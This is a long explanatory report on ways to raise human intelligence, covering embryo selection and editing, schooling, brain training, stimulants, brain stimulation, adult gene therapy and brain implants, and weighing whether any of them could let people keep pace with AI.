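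Animal breeding is the best evidence that selection can go well beyond the natural range. Chickens bred for meat weighed more than four times as much in 2005 as a 1957 breed did at the same age. But they developed serious health problems, and Karavani and colleagues cite broilers and dairy cattle as a warning. Defenders of germline engineering answer that farmers chose to trade health for growth and parents would not. That is a fair reply, but breeders could also watch each generation grow up and correct their mistakes. Researchers who ran through ten generations in a dish would not see the results until the first children were old enough to test.

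Side effects that hardly matter in ordinary embryo selection could become large under much stronger selection. Suppose the intelligence score has a correlation of 0.1 with the tendency to develop some disease. Choosing the best of ten embryos would raise that tendency by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Selection that raised the score by ten standard deviations would raise the tendency by one, enough to increase the share of people with the disease from 1 percent to about 9 percent. Genes associated with higher IQ are also associated with a greater risk of autism and anorexia, but with a lower risk of most other psychiatric disorders, so selection would often reduce a child's risk. A laboratory could also select for mental health at the same time and accept a smaller gain in intelligence, but this would protect only against harms that researchers already know how to predict.

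None of this rules out large gains. An increase of 20 or 30 IQ points would require less extrapolation than one of 50, and a cautious program could raise the amount of genetic change gradually. But this would add decades, because each step would have to wait for the children from the previous one to grow up.

### What companies sell, and where it is legal

Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus, all American companies, lead the market for embryo scores. Orchid and Genomic Prediction mostly advertise lower risks of disease. Stein (2026) reported in NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* that Herasight also offers predictions of height, longevity and IQ. Nucleus says it can screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict traits including eye color and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps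 parents*. A full cycle of sequencing, scoring and selection costs $50,000 to $200,000, according to City News Service.

In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, an American industry watchdog, recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it can accurately tell which embryo will be the smartest. According to Freedom Bunker, it found that the company's evidence "failed to establish the accuracy of identifying the highest-IQ embryo". Nucleus said it would appeal. The ruling concerned earlier evidence, since it came a week before the company released its new model, but the new model probably can't pick the smartest embryo reliably either. The height score that identified the tallest child in only seven of 28 families had an R² of 24 percent, higher than Nucleus claims for intelligence. Selecting embryos by such a score can still improve the average result, even if it usually misses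 the best embryo.

The American Society for Reproductive Medicine, the main US body for fertility doctors, concluded in December 2025 that polygenic screening "should not be used clinically at this time". Herasight responds to such doubts in *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* by citing its tests on siblings, which are the right kind of test. It also says that companies differ greatly in how well their scores work, and outsiders struggle to check this because the companies keep their exact methods secret. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) describes scientists as divided over the technology.

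No US law stops parents from choosing embryos by predicted IQ. In Britain, clinics may screen embryos only to prevent serious disease, as Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies* explained in 2019. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that some British patients had got around this by requesting their embryos' raw data and sending it to Herasight. Much of Europe has rules like Britain's. China and Israel did not permit selection for traits when Karavani and colleagues reviewed the law in 2019.

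Governments treat editing far more strictly. A 2020 survey led by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In 2015, the US Congress added a condition to the Food and Drug Administration's budget that bars the agency from considering proposals to do this, and it has renewed the condition repeatedly.

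### Consent

Benson-Tilsen lists the child's inability to consent as a drawback that methods for adults don't share. The usual reply is that no child consents to its genes, its parents or its schooling. Whether that reply is good enough depends on the method.

Selection affects which child is born, and that child would probably not have existed otherwise. The child can therefore hardly claim that selection made it worse off, unless its life is so bad that it would rather not have lived. The philosopher Derek Parfit made this puzzle famous as the non-identity problem. Editing an embryo is more like operating on a patient, because a botched edit can harm a child who would otherwise have been healthy. In *The Ethics of Genetic Cognitive Enhancement*, the philosopher Marcelo de Araujo argues that selection deserves more attention relative to editing than it gets, because it is likely to reach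 the market first. Selection has since done so.

A child born through iterated selection would have no living genetic parents, because its genetic parents would be embryos that never developed. The philosopher Robert Sparrow counted this as a harm. A commenter on *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection* replies that if laboratories could make both eggs and sperm from stem cells, the people raising the child could often be its biological parents too, which would largely remove the harm.

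Consent matters most for strong amplification, because the first children would bear risks that nobody could measure, partly for the benefit of others. Parents accept risks for a sick child who may gain from a new treatment. It is much harder to justify exposing a healthy future child to unknown risks because the world needs better AI researchers, especially since the child might not want to become one. Benson-Tilsen answers that designers could also give the child genes for exceptional health and sanity. That would reduce the risk if the designers' predictions were accurate, but those predictions would still be untested when the first children were born.

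### The charge of eugenics

Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the improvement of humanity through breeding, and intelligence was one of the traits he cared about most. In the twentieth century, American states sterilized more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws. Nazi Germany sterilized about 400,000 and murdered many disabled people. Critics see embryo scoring as a return to the same ambition. One example is Biopolitical Times' *Polygenic Traits, Human Embryos, and Eugenic Dreams*, from a group that campaigns against such uses of genetics. Karavani and colleagues found a small gain from screening embryos for complex traits and expected it to grow, but the article incorrectly says they "debunked" the idea.

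*The effective altruist case for using genetic enhancement* replies that the crimes of the past consisted of coercion, while parents who use the new technology choose it freely. It argues that the people who now want to coerce parents are those who would ban it. This rebuts the claim that choosing an embryo is morally like forced sterilization, but it doesn't rule out subtler kinds of pressure. If most families in a school district selected their embryos, others might feel that they had to. Parents of a disabled child might also get less sympathy once people believed the parents could have avoided the disability.

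Unequal access is a separate worry, and it becomes more serious the better the technology works. Three extra IQ points for the children of a few hundred rich families would make little difference, since those families can already buy private schools and tutors. If the gain were fifty points, the children of people who could pay might take most of the leading positions within a generation. Governments could narrow that gap by paying for treatment, as some already do for IVF. But even free treatment would favor families of European ancestry until researchers had collected enough genetic data from everyone else.

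## Can training, drugs or treatment make adults much smarter?

Adults who want to become more capable need something that works on a brain that has already formed, which rules out embryo selection and germline editing. The candidates range from ordinary study to gene therapy, and school has by far the most evidence behind it.

### Schooling

People who spend longer in education score higher on intelligence tests, but part of the reason is that bright children stay in school longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) pooled 42 datasets covering 615,812 people to separate the effect of education from this selection. The estimated gain per extra year of education was 1.2 IQ points in studies that compared adults with similar childhood scores, 2.1 in studies of reforms that kept pupils in school longer, and 5.2 in studies of children born just before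 or after the school-entry cutoff, who are almost the same age but a school year apart. The average over all the results was 3.4 points.

One of the reforms was in Norway, which raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972. Districts made the change at different times, so researchers could compare young men who were largely similar except in how much schooling they had to complete. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* cites an estimate that each extra year of schooling raised IQ by 3.7 points, based on over 100,000 men who took the army's test at 19.

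The 5.2-point figure is the least informative about adults. It comes from children of about ten, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that checked whether the gain lasted. The gain was also larger on tests of material that schools teach. The lowest figure may still be too high. A test at age ten measures ability imperfectly, so among children with equal scores, those who later go to university probably started out slightly brighter, which inflates the estimated effect of education. Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, corrected for this and other measurement problems in one of the British datasets and estimated a gain of 0.4 points per year of higher education, so a four-year degree would add less than two points.

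In children, schooling compares well with genetic selection. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, studied 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 and found that two years of school affected their test scores more than inequalities in either family background or polygenic scores did. But nobody can extrapolate this to twenty extra years of school. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study of whether the gains add up, and Eriksson and colleagues found somewhat larger gains in the first two years of higher education than later. It's also unclear whether education raises general ability or only particular skills. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* tested both possibilities in older Scots, and its results favored particular skills.

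### The rise in test scores

Whole populations have gained much more than two or three points. Average scores rose by about three points a decade over the twentieth century, a trend psychologists call the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* reports a worldwide gain of about 30 points between 1909 and 2013. Scores for fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, rose by about 35 points, and scores for acquired knowledge rose by about 25.

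Taken literally, these numbers mean that the average person of 1909 would have an IQ of about 70 by modern standards, low enough to suggest an intellectual disability. Flynn thought this absurd and looked for another explanation. He suggested that a child in 1900, asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, might have answered that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. The correct answer on the test is that both are mammals. Schools and modern jobs have since taught people to sort things into abstract categories and to reason about hypothetical cases, and both habits raise IQ scores.

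Norway again has some of the best data, because its armed forces have given conscripts the same test since 1954. Scores rose until the early 1990s and then fell. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018) found the same rise, turning point and fall among brothers, so a change in which families were having children can't be the cause. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, traced most of the rise to puzzles with shapes, and the fall to words and arithmetic. They concluded that general ability explained neither change. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* points out that some of the words on the test have gone out of use and that people now leave arithmetic to machines.

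Gains were also uneven in American data. *To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) examined test scores from 1,187 children in Louisville, tested between 1957 and 1999. The gains varied widely between subtests and were not proportional to how strongly each subtest reflects general ability. A change in environment can evidently raise scores by two standard deviations in a century without improving general reasoning by as much.

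### Brain training

Brain-training programs try to improve general ability directly, usually by exercising working memory. In a typical task, called n-back, letters appear one after another and the player says whether each one matches the letter two or three places earlier. Players get much better at this task, but their general ability improves only if the gains transfer to other tasks.

The benefit shrinks sharply as the test becomes less like the training. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* summarizes a review of 87 studies. In that review, training improved performance by about 0.8 standard deviations on the trained tasks or very similar ones, 0.3 on other memory tasks, and less than 0.1 on verbal ability, arithmetic and other measures related to intelligence. On the IQ scale, those gains would be about 12 points, 4.5 points and less than 1.5 points.

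Even the last of these may not be real. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, drew on 14 meta-analyses with 21,968 participants, covering memory training, video games, music and chess. The average effect on abilities unlike the ones trained was 0.12 standard deviations. It fell to zero when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results and counted only studies whose control group did some other engaging activity and so also expected to improve. *Can we enhance working memory?* pooled 33 comparisons with 2,729 participants and found an effect on fluid intelligence of 0.007 standard deviations, or about a tenth of an IQ point.

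A newer analysis of 55 studies, *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), is slightly more favorable. It separated tasks that require constant updating, such as n-back, from tasks in which people repeat a list. Training on updating tasks improved abilities other than memory by 0.12 standard deviations, while list tasks had almost no effect. But Gobet and Sala also found 0.12 before their corrections, and Fu and colleagues did not require studies to have an active control group, so participants' expectations could explain the gain.

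Some researchers still think intensive training can raise intelligence. In an experiment in Yugoslavia, Radivoy Kvashchev gave secondary-school students three years of practice in creative problem-solving, and they gained about seven IQ points more than the control group. *We Can Boost IQ* reanalyzes the results and argues that the gain was larger. Its case depends partly on treating each student as a separate observation, although students in the same class share a teacher and influence one another. Three years of teaching is also more like schooling than like using an app, so a gain of a few points would not be surprising.

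For older people, slowing decline is a more realistic aim. In a German trial, *Cognitive training gain transfer in cognitively healthy aging*, 74 of 180 older adults improved on an untrained reasoning task after four weeks, but only 19 of them kept the gain for three months. *Effects of Computerized Cognitive Training on Vesicular Acetylcholine Transporter Levels* cites a much larger American trial in which training in visual speed reduced dementia by 29 to 48 percent over ten years, depending on the hours completed. If that result holds up, it would be a major benefit, but the training would preserve ability rather than raise it.

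### Stimulant drugs

Students and office workers take prescription stimulants hoping to think better. The most common are methylphenidate (Ritalin), amphetamines, and modafinil, which doctors prescribe for excessive sleepiness. In healthy people, the most consistent benefit is to memory. *The impact of neuroscience on society* reports that methylphenidate and amphetamine help people recall material after a delay. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* cites a meta-analysis in which methylphenidate had some effect on memory but did not significantly improve attention or planning.

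Most such trials use simple laboratory tests, but *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) used a harder problem. Participants saw items, each with a weight and a value, and had to fill a knapsack with the most valuable combination that stayed under a weight limit. No simple rule always gives the best answer, and the number of combinations grows very fast with the number of items. Forty adults aged 18 to 35 came in four times, at least a week apart, and took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo in random order, one per visit.

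The drugs made people try harder. On methylphenidate, they spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem and moved about six more items in or out of the knapsack than on placebo. But they didn't find the best answer more often, the average value of their knapsacks was slightly lower, and each move achieved less. Their first full knapsack also had less in common with the best one, which suggests that they were choosing less systematically.

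People whose moves were better than average on placebo tended to make worse than average moves on each drug, and vice versa. Chance alone would pull the best performers back toward the average, but not below it. Still, the study tested single doses in 40 people who were not used to the drugs, and better memory could not have helped them with the puzzle.

A German trial published in 2017 suggests that the extra effort sometimes helps. Thirty-nine chess players took modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine or a placebo and played 3,059 fast games against a computer. All three drugs made them think longer, so they lost more games on time, and their overall results did not improve. When the researchers excluded those losses, players did better on modafinil and methylphenidate than on placebo. That comparison probably overstates the drugs' benefit, because people are most likely to run out of time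 in difficult games. In both experiments, the drugs changed how long people worked on a problem more than how well they could reason about it.

### Electrical stimulation

Devices for non-invasive brain stimulation pass a weak current through the scalp, making the neurons underneath slightly more or less likely to fire. In 2015 Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled studies of healthy people who had received one session of direct current and found no reliable effect on any mental ability. The same year, a team at the University of North Carolina gave 40 adults an IQ test twice, with real or fake stimulation before the second attempt. The people who received fake stimulation gained about ten points, just from having seen the test before, while those who received real stimulation gained just under six.

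Results look better in recent trials, which use alternating or randomly varying currents over several days. Shrey Grover and colleagues (2022) stimulated the brains of 150 people aged 65 to 88 for 20 minutes a day on four days. Depending on the brain region and frequency, participants became better at recalling either the beginning or the end of a list of 20 words, and the benefit lasted at least a month. The senior researcher, Robert Reinhart, put the gain at four to six words. In a 2025 study by George Zacharopoulos and colleagues, 72 young adults practiced arithmetic for five days with real or fake stimulation. The current helped people with weak connections between the frontal and parietal parts of the brain learn methods of calculation, but did little for the rest.

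These benefits went mainly to people with more room to improve, and concerned one skill at a time. A 2013 experiment suggests there may also be a drawback. Teresa Iuculano and Roi Cohen Kadosh taught 19 people a new set of number symbols. Stimulating one brain region helped them learn the symbols faster but made them worse at using them automatically, and stimulating another did the opposite. Such a small study is only a hint, but this is the kind of trade-off we would expect from Algernon's law.

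### Gains from knowledge and method

General reasoning barely improved in any of these trials, but practice can greatly improve performance on a particular task. Around 1980, Anders Ericsson and colleagues asked a student known as SF to repeat strings of random digits for about an hour a day, several days a week. He started at seven digits, like most people, and could repeat 79 after about 230 hours. SF, a keen runner, had learned to remember groups of digits as running times. When the researchers switched to letters, he could repeat only about six.

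SF had learned a method that he could explain to other people, though his memory was no larger than before. Knowledge and methods can grow much further than general ability because people can build on each other's discoveries, as they did with written numerals and algebra, while each child has to develop the ability to reason anew. Engelbart expected most progress to come from improvements in knowledge and methods, and AI tutors may spread these faster.

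Benson-Tilsen doubts that better habits of thought would be enough to solve the problems that worry him. He points out in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* that thinking is invisible and poorly understood, so people can't inspect a good thinker's method, copy it and correct its faults as they would with software. This difficulty is greatest in philosophy, where he thinks the hardest problems of AI safety lie, and smallest in mathematics, where much of the thinking ends up on paper.

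### Changing the adult brain

People who want much larger gains in adults have proposed treatments that nobody has yet tried for this purpose. In the LessWrong post "Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible" (2023), GeneSmith and kman suggested editing the DNA in an adult's neurons. Viruses or tiny fat particles would carry the editing tools into the brain, where the tools would change many genetic variants linked to intelligence.

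Benson-Tilsen puts the "optimistic ceiling" for this method at two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. This is a guess that no experiment supports, and he says he made up the numbers in the table that introduces his article. He expects much less from editing adults than from editing embryos because many of the relevant genes have already had their effect by adulthood, damage has built up, and the treatment would miss many cells.

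The most immediate problem is getting gene editors into the brain. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with an editor designed to correct one faulty letter in his DNA. The fat particles carrying the editor could reach the right cells because his disease affects the liver, where such particles collect naturally. The blood-brain barrier, a tight lining in the brain's blood vessels, keeps most of these particles out of the brain. Some viruses can cross it, but the immune system tends to attack them after the first dose, and a treatment with hundreds of edits would probably need several doses.

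Editing also damages DNA. If each edit carried a one in 1,000 risk of an unwanted change somewhere in the cell, about 39 percent of cells would have at least one such change after 500 edits. Laboratories can test embryo cells and discard the damaged ones, but nobody can do that with neurons inside a living person, and the brain replaces few or none of the neurons it loses.

Another idea is to help adults learn as easily as children do. The body often uses a single signaling molecule, such as a hormone, to switch on a program of development, so a few molecules might be enough to make an adult brain more flexible. Animal experiments offer some support. In adult rats, dissolving the perineuronal nets, a mesh that forms around some neurons as the brain matures, restored a kind of visual learning normally confined to youth. In mice, however, dissolving the nets in another region made fearful memories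 easier to erase, so a treatment that helped adults learn might also make them forget. Benson-Tilsen says he has not looked into the idea enough to know whether it makes sense. He notes that childhood learning may also depend on long-range connections that the brain has since permanently removed.

Benson-Tilsen also imagines growing more than 100 million neurons in a dish and having surgeons transplant them into the brain. In a trial reported in 2025, 12 people with Parkinson's disease received at most about five million cells each, and those cells were meant to replace a missing chemical, not to improve thinking. Even 100 million would add little more than 0.1 percent to the brain's 86 billion neurons. Nobody knows how to grow high-quality neurons in a dish, or whether an adult brain would use them. The most encouraging result comes from mice that received human glia, the brain's supporting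 cells, and then learned faster than ordinary mice. But they received the cells as newborns, while their brains were still developing.

Data on all of these treatments is scarce. Geneticists can learn which variants matter from millions of people who already carry them, but no such record exists for treatments that nobody has had. *FAQ*, an online essay that defends germline engineering against the charge of being too slow, points out that researchers might treat one volunteer, wait a year and have a single data point. Animal tests can show whether a treatment is safe, but not much about whether it would help a person with philosophy. *FAQ* therefore predicts that adult methods will take decades too, unless someone funds an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which its author would probably leave germline work to join.

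### Should small gains come first?

Small gains can benefit people working now. A drug that made AI safety researchers slightly better at their jobs could help them this year, with no wait for children to grow up. Small gains can also add up across a population. By one estimate, adding iodine to American salt in the 1920s raised IQ by about 15 points in the quarter of the population that had been getting the least iodine.

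But a population can correct a deficiency only once, and this helps people who have it rather than those who are already exceptional. Benson-Tilsen strongly favors removing lead from the environment, for instance, but doesn't expect it to raise the highest intelligence people reach. Similar methods also tend not to combine, since someone who has had enough coffee gains little from another stimulant. Methods that work in different ways might combine better, but nobody has shown that they add up to a large gain.

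Because IQ follows a bell curve, a large gain for a few people can produce more exceptional people than a small gain for everyone. If everyone gained five points, the number of people with IQs above 160 would roughly quadruple. A treatment that added 45 points would multiply that number by six even if only one person in 1,000 received it. The fourfold estimate also assumes that people at the top would gain as much as everyone else, which looks doubtful given the knapsack experiment.

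Small gains are also hard to detect. A trial that tested each person once would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a three-point improvement, but only six per group to detect a thirty-point one. Testing people both before and after treatment reduces the number needed, but practice can then raise scores by more than the treatment does. Researchers could therefore study a drug or a stimulator for years without learning whether it works. Sleep, lead removal and schooling for children who lack it don't depend on this kind of research, because people already know how to provide them and have other reasons to do so.

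## Could brain implants or emulated brains keep pace with AI?

Adult brains have proved hard to improve with training, drugs or stimulation. Two other proposals rely on computers. A brain-computer interface would connect a brain to a computer, and whole brain emulation would run a copy of the brain as software. Both appeal to people who want to keep pace with AI, because enhancements built on computers might improve as fast as computers do.

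### The argument for merging

Musk's case starts with how slowly people communicate. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, from August 2024, he estimates that people say and type so little that they average less than one bit a second over a full day. Computers can exchange trillions of bits a second. He says that for a well-meaning AI, a conversation with a person would be "like talking to a tree". According to 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), Musk repeated the argument in September 2026, putting the human peak at about 100 bits a second and adding that faster communication would improve the alignment between people and machines.

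Musk also thinks people would remain the AI's "source of will" in the partnership. In his view, the cortex, the planning part of the brain, works mostly to satisfy the older limbic system, which supplies the desires. He sees phones and computers as a third layer that serves both, and thinks AI would be a far more powerful one.

In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman argues that people and AI had better become one team, because two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict. He doesn't mention the speed of communication. He defines the merger broadly enough to include electrodes in the brain or a close friendship with a chatbot, and he thinks phones and social media have already begun it. Musk has used a similar argument. Axios' *Elon Musk* quotes his warning that humans pushed other primates into a few small habitats after becoming smarter than them.

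Musk's argument requires a fast connection, but a fast connection doesn't create the shared interests that Altman's argument requires. Colleagues on the same office network can still work against each other. Musk's comparison with the limbic system has the same weakness. The cortex can't leave the limbic system behind because they evolved together and depend on the same body, whereas an AI could keep running without the person connected to it.

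### How implants read and write brain signals

When a neuron fires, the voltage around it changes for about a thousandth of a second, and an electrode within roughly a tenth of a millimeter can detect the change. Vance's *The Merge*, a magazine profile that shares its title with Altman's essay, describes how Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, got his electrodes in January 2024. Arbaugh had been paralyzed from the neck down since an accident in 2016. A surgeon removed a circle of bone from his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying the electrodes into his motor cortex, which controls movement.

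The software then has to learn what the signals mean. The patient tries to move a hand in various directions while the implant records which neurons fire faster for each direction. One neuron might respond most to leftward movements and another to upward ones. By combining signals from hundreds of neurons, the software can estimate where the patient wants a cursor to go. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a similar system for typing, in which patients try to move individual fingers and an AI model predicts which keys they would have hit. To decode speech, the software matches signals meant for the tongue and larynx to the sounds that make up words.

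*Neuralink впервые показала, как мысленная речь превращается в слова* (2026) explains that the implant works only when the user deliberately tries to speak or imagines a movement, and that it doesn't pick up passing thoughts or memories.

An implant can also write signals by sending a small current through an electrode, which makes nearby neurons fire. More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which restore some hearing by stimulating the nerve of the inner ear at about 20 points. Neuralink's planned Blindsight device would stimulate the visual cortex so that blind people see points of light. Musk expects a coarse picture at first and eventually one sharper than normal sight, perhaps including infrared, but Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which compiles the company's announcements, found no date for a human trial. Engineers can attempt this because neighboring parts of the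 visual cortex correspond to neighboring parts of the scene, but they have no such map for a person's knowledge of chemistry.

### What trials had shown by late 2026

Neuralink announced in January 2026 that 21 people were taking part in its trials. BASENOR's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials* (2026) reported a 26th participant in June, but based this on a single social media post. The trials are taking place in the United States, Canada, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, and no health authority has approved the device for general use.

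Most participants use the implant to control a cursor. One way to measure their speed is to have them select squares in a grid. Picking the right square out of 1,024 conveys 10 bits, so someone who does this once a second communicates at 10 bits a second. According to Neuralink, able-bodied people using a mouse average 8 to 10 bits a second. Several participants have reached that range, and one, Nick, exceeded 10 in his first week.

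In October, Neuralink said it had set a record after training its software on more than 50,000 hours of participants' recordings. The News' *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* adds that engineers transferred one participant's model to another, changing only 1 percent of it, and it worked better than the second person's previous model. Future patients might therefore need less time to set up their implants.

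BrainGate, a long-running academic project, tested its finger-typing system on two people. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports that the faster one got 1.6 percent of words wrong and that the software needed as few as 30 sentences of practice. Stanford's *Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute* describes a system that decoded attempted speech much faster in 2023, but got about one word in four wrong when the patient could use a large vocabulary. The table gives the best rates for typing and speech and converts them at one bit per character, with five characters to a word.

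| System | What the person does | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainGate, 2021 | Imagines handwriting | 18 | 1.5 |
| BrainGate, 2026 | Tries to move fingers | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink, 2026 | Imagines moving ten fingers | 40 | 3.3 |
| Stanford, 2023 | Tries to speak | 62 | 5.2 |
| Expert typist | Types by hand | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink's target for speech | Tries to speak | 140 | 12 |

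These are remarkable gains for people who have lost the use of their hands or voice. Arbaugh has gone back to university, and a paralyzed medical student uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day. In late October, a participant in Neuralink's speech trial phoned his wife in a synthetic voice and gave commands to Grok, an AI agent. CHIP's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that the company has tried these features with only one person and has published no detailed figures for speed or accuracy. In March, according to Clubic's *Je parle avec mon esprit !*, the speech system still took several seconds to produce words and made mistakes.

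None of the typing or speech systems gives anyone an ability beyond the normal human range. Even if Neuralink meets its target for speech, participants will communicate at about the speed of ordinary conversation. For someone with working hands, brain surgery would at best provide slightly better control of a cursor than a mouse does.

Musk plans to go further and wants to give paralyzed people faster communication than anyone has now. In 2024 he suggested that implants might reach a million bits a second within five years. Starting from about 10 bits a second at the end of 2026, their speed would have to double every two months to reach that rate by August 2029. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026), he accepts that current devices are far from what he has in mind.

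Paradromics, a competitor, already advertises more than 200 bits a second in its *Clinical Study*. The company developed that benchmark in sheep by playing them tones and working out from their brain signals which tones they had heard. The benchmark shows how much information an implant can pick up when researchers supply it, but not whether a person could produce anything worth sending at that rate.

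Other companies hope to avoid opening the skull. Synchron threads its device through a blood vessel. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, launched in January 2026 with $252 million. It plans to replace electrodes with ultrasound and molecules that interact with neurons. Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) quotes the company as saying it thinks "in decades rather than years". MPost's *OpenAI Leads Seed Investment In Merge Labs To Advance AI-Powered Brain–Computer Interfaces* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which Altman runs, is its largest investor.

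Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, is much more optimistic about timing and expects people to address AI mainly by thought within a couple of years, using a headband. In an imagined scene from 2027, the wearer glances at a chart and feels confused by its labels. A model turns this vague reaction into a written request, and an AI agent redraws the chart. Later the wearer thinks briefly about a lunch appointment, and the agent starts preparing for it without being asked. Most of the detail in these requests would come from the model's guesses about what the wearer wants. That could be convenient, but the wearer would communicate no more than before and would leave somewhat more decisions to the model.

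### Would a faster connection make people more capable?

MIRI expects that brain implants won't let humans keep up with AI. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two of the institute's leaders, opens with "No." It points out that screens are already a technology for sending information straight into the brain. A screen can display a page of text instantly, but an adult takes a minute or two to read it. The delay comes from understanding the words, so an implant that delivered the same page faster would save almost no time.

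An implant would have to install understanding directly to do better than a screen. Someone who learns organic chemistry gains facts, but also changes what they notice, what they expect and how they approach problems, all in connection with what they already knew. MIRI observes that scientists are still far from decoding the "data format" in which brains store this knowledge. An implant that writes to the brain could make a person see a flash or hear a tone, but nobody knows which neurons to stimulate to give them an understanding of chemistry.

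Evidence on output also suggests that the bottleneck is mostly in thinking. If nerves and muscles slowed people down, an implant that bypassed them should allow much faster control than a mouse. In Neuralink's January figures, the implant and mouse rates were nearly the same, and close to Zheng and Meister's 10 bits a second. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade*, an essay that calls for merging with machines before people lose control of AI, makes the same point. Musk himself expects people who could communicate faster to become more verbose, because having to compress an idea into a few words forces them to work out what matters.

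The best argument for reading more from the brain is that it could capture things people know but can't put into words. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* suggests that a system with access to brain data might grasp the half-formed connections behind an essay someone wants to write, and express them better than the writer could. This would help people without requiring them to think faster, but only if they could trust the AI. The commenter argues that an AI that wanted to help would already understand people well through speech, and that nobody should give an AI they distrust access to their brain. This weakens Musk's claim that faster communication would improve alignment, because an AI can understand what people want and still not care.

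MIRI's last objection would apply even to a perfect implant. If a person could download experiences and control ten computers at once by thought, an AI could do the same thing ten thousand times faster with a million computers. MIRI compares trying to keep up with AI to building a cyborg horse in 1908 to race Ford's Model T. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car may be possible in principle, but engineers would build the racing car well before the horse, because they can choose every part of a car but must work around a horse's body, which evolved for something else.

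The comparison is a good argument against hoping to match AI in speed or skill. It applies less to Musk's "source of will", since a passenger can choose the destination without running as fast as the car. People in that position would need reliable control over the AI, which they could have without an implant.

### From a thousand connections to a million

Benson-Tilsen sees more promise in connecting neurons to other neurons than to computers, because no programmer knows how to write code whose output a brain could use in its thinking, while neurons already organize themselves around each other's signals. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* therefore proposes placing electrodes in several areas of one brain and linking them electronically, to add to the brain's own long-range wiring.

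He estimates that this would need more than a million connections to have a major effect on problem-solving, while implants in 2024 offered fewer than 10,000. The million figure is a guess, but the gap has hardly changed. Neuralink's implant still has about 1,000 electrodes. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reported that only about 400 were providing signals in the second patient, and 10 to 15 percent in Arbaugh. Neuralink says signals have since improved in 18 of the 20 participants who came after Arbaugh.

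The company plans to move to 3,000 electrodes. *2026 Annual Report*, McGill's personal newsletter, gives the company's later goals as 10,000 channels in 2027 and 25,000 in 2028. Even 25,000 would be only a fortieth of a million. In 2025, a team led by Columbia University described a chip with 65,536 electrodes, but it can record from only 1,024 at a time. It also sits on the surface of the brain, where each electrode picks up the combined activity of many neurons.

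In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, going from a thousand neurons to a million would take 70 years. Companies with hundreds of millions of dollars may well go faster, but METR's time horizons for AI are doubling every few months.

Adding electrodes also damages the brain. Benson-Tilsen says that current electrodes kill more neurons than they record from, and that people can tolerate this with a thousand electrodes but might not with a million. Real synapses also carry signals in both directions, and the brain may need this feedback to learn. He suggests that linking two people's brains might require a hundred times fewer connections and so be possible soon. They could communicate faster than by talking, but he doubts they would be much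 better at philosophy than two people in conversation.

### A model of the race

Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, concludes from a mathematical model that implants alone are "insufficient to compete with advanced AI". In the model, AI ability grows exponentially. Users can add unlimited external computing power, but the thinking that makes their consent valid has to happen in their own brains, which can exchange only so much information with the machine. There is therefore a fixed limit on how much a person can authentically agree to, however good the machine becomes.

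Exponential growth eventually passes any such limit. Kitamura's alternative is to add brain organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells in a laboratory. In the model, this tissue counts as part of the user's brain and can grow without limit, so organoids, unlike implants, can keep up with AI.

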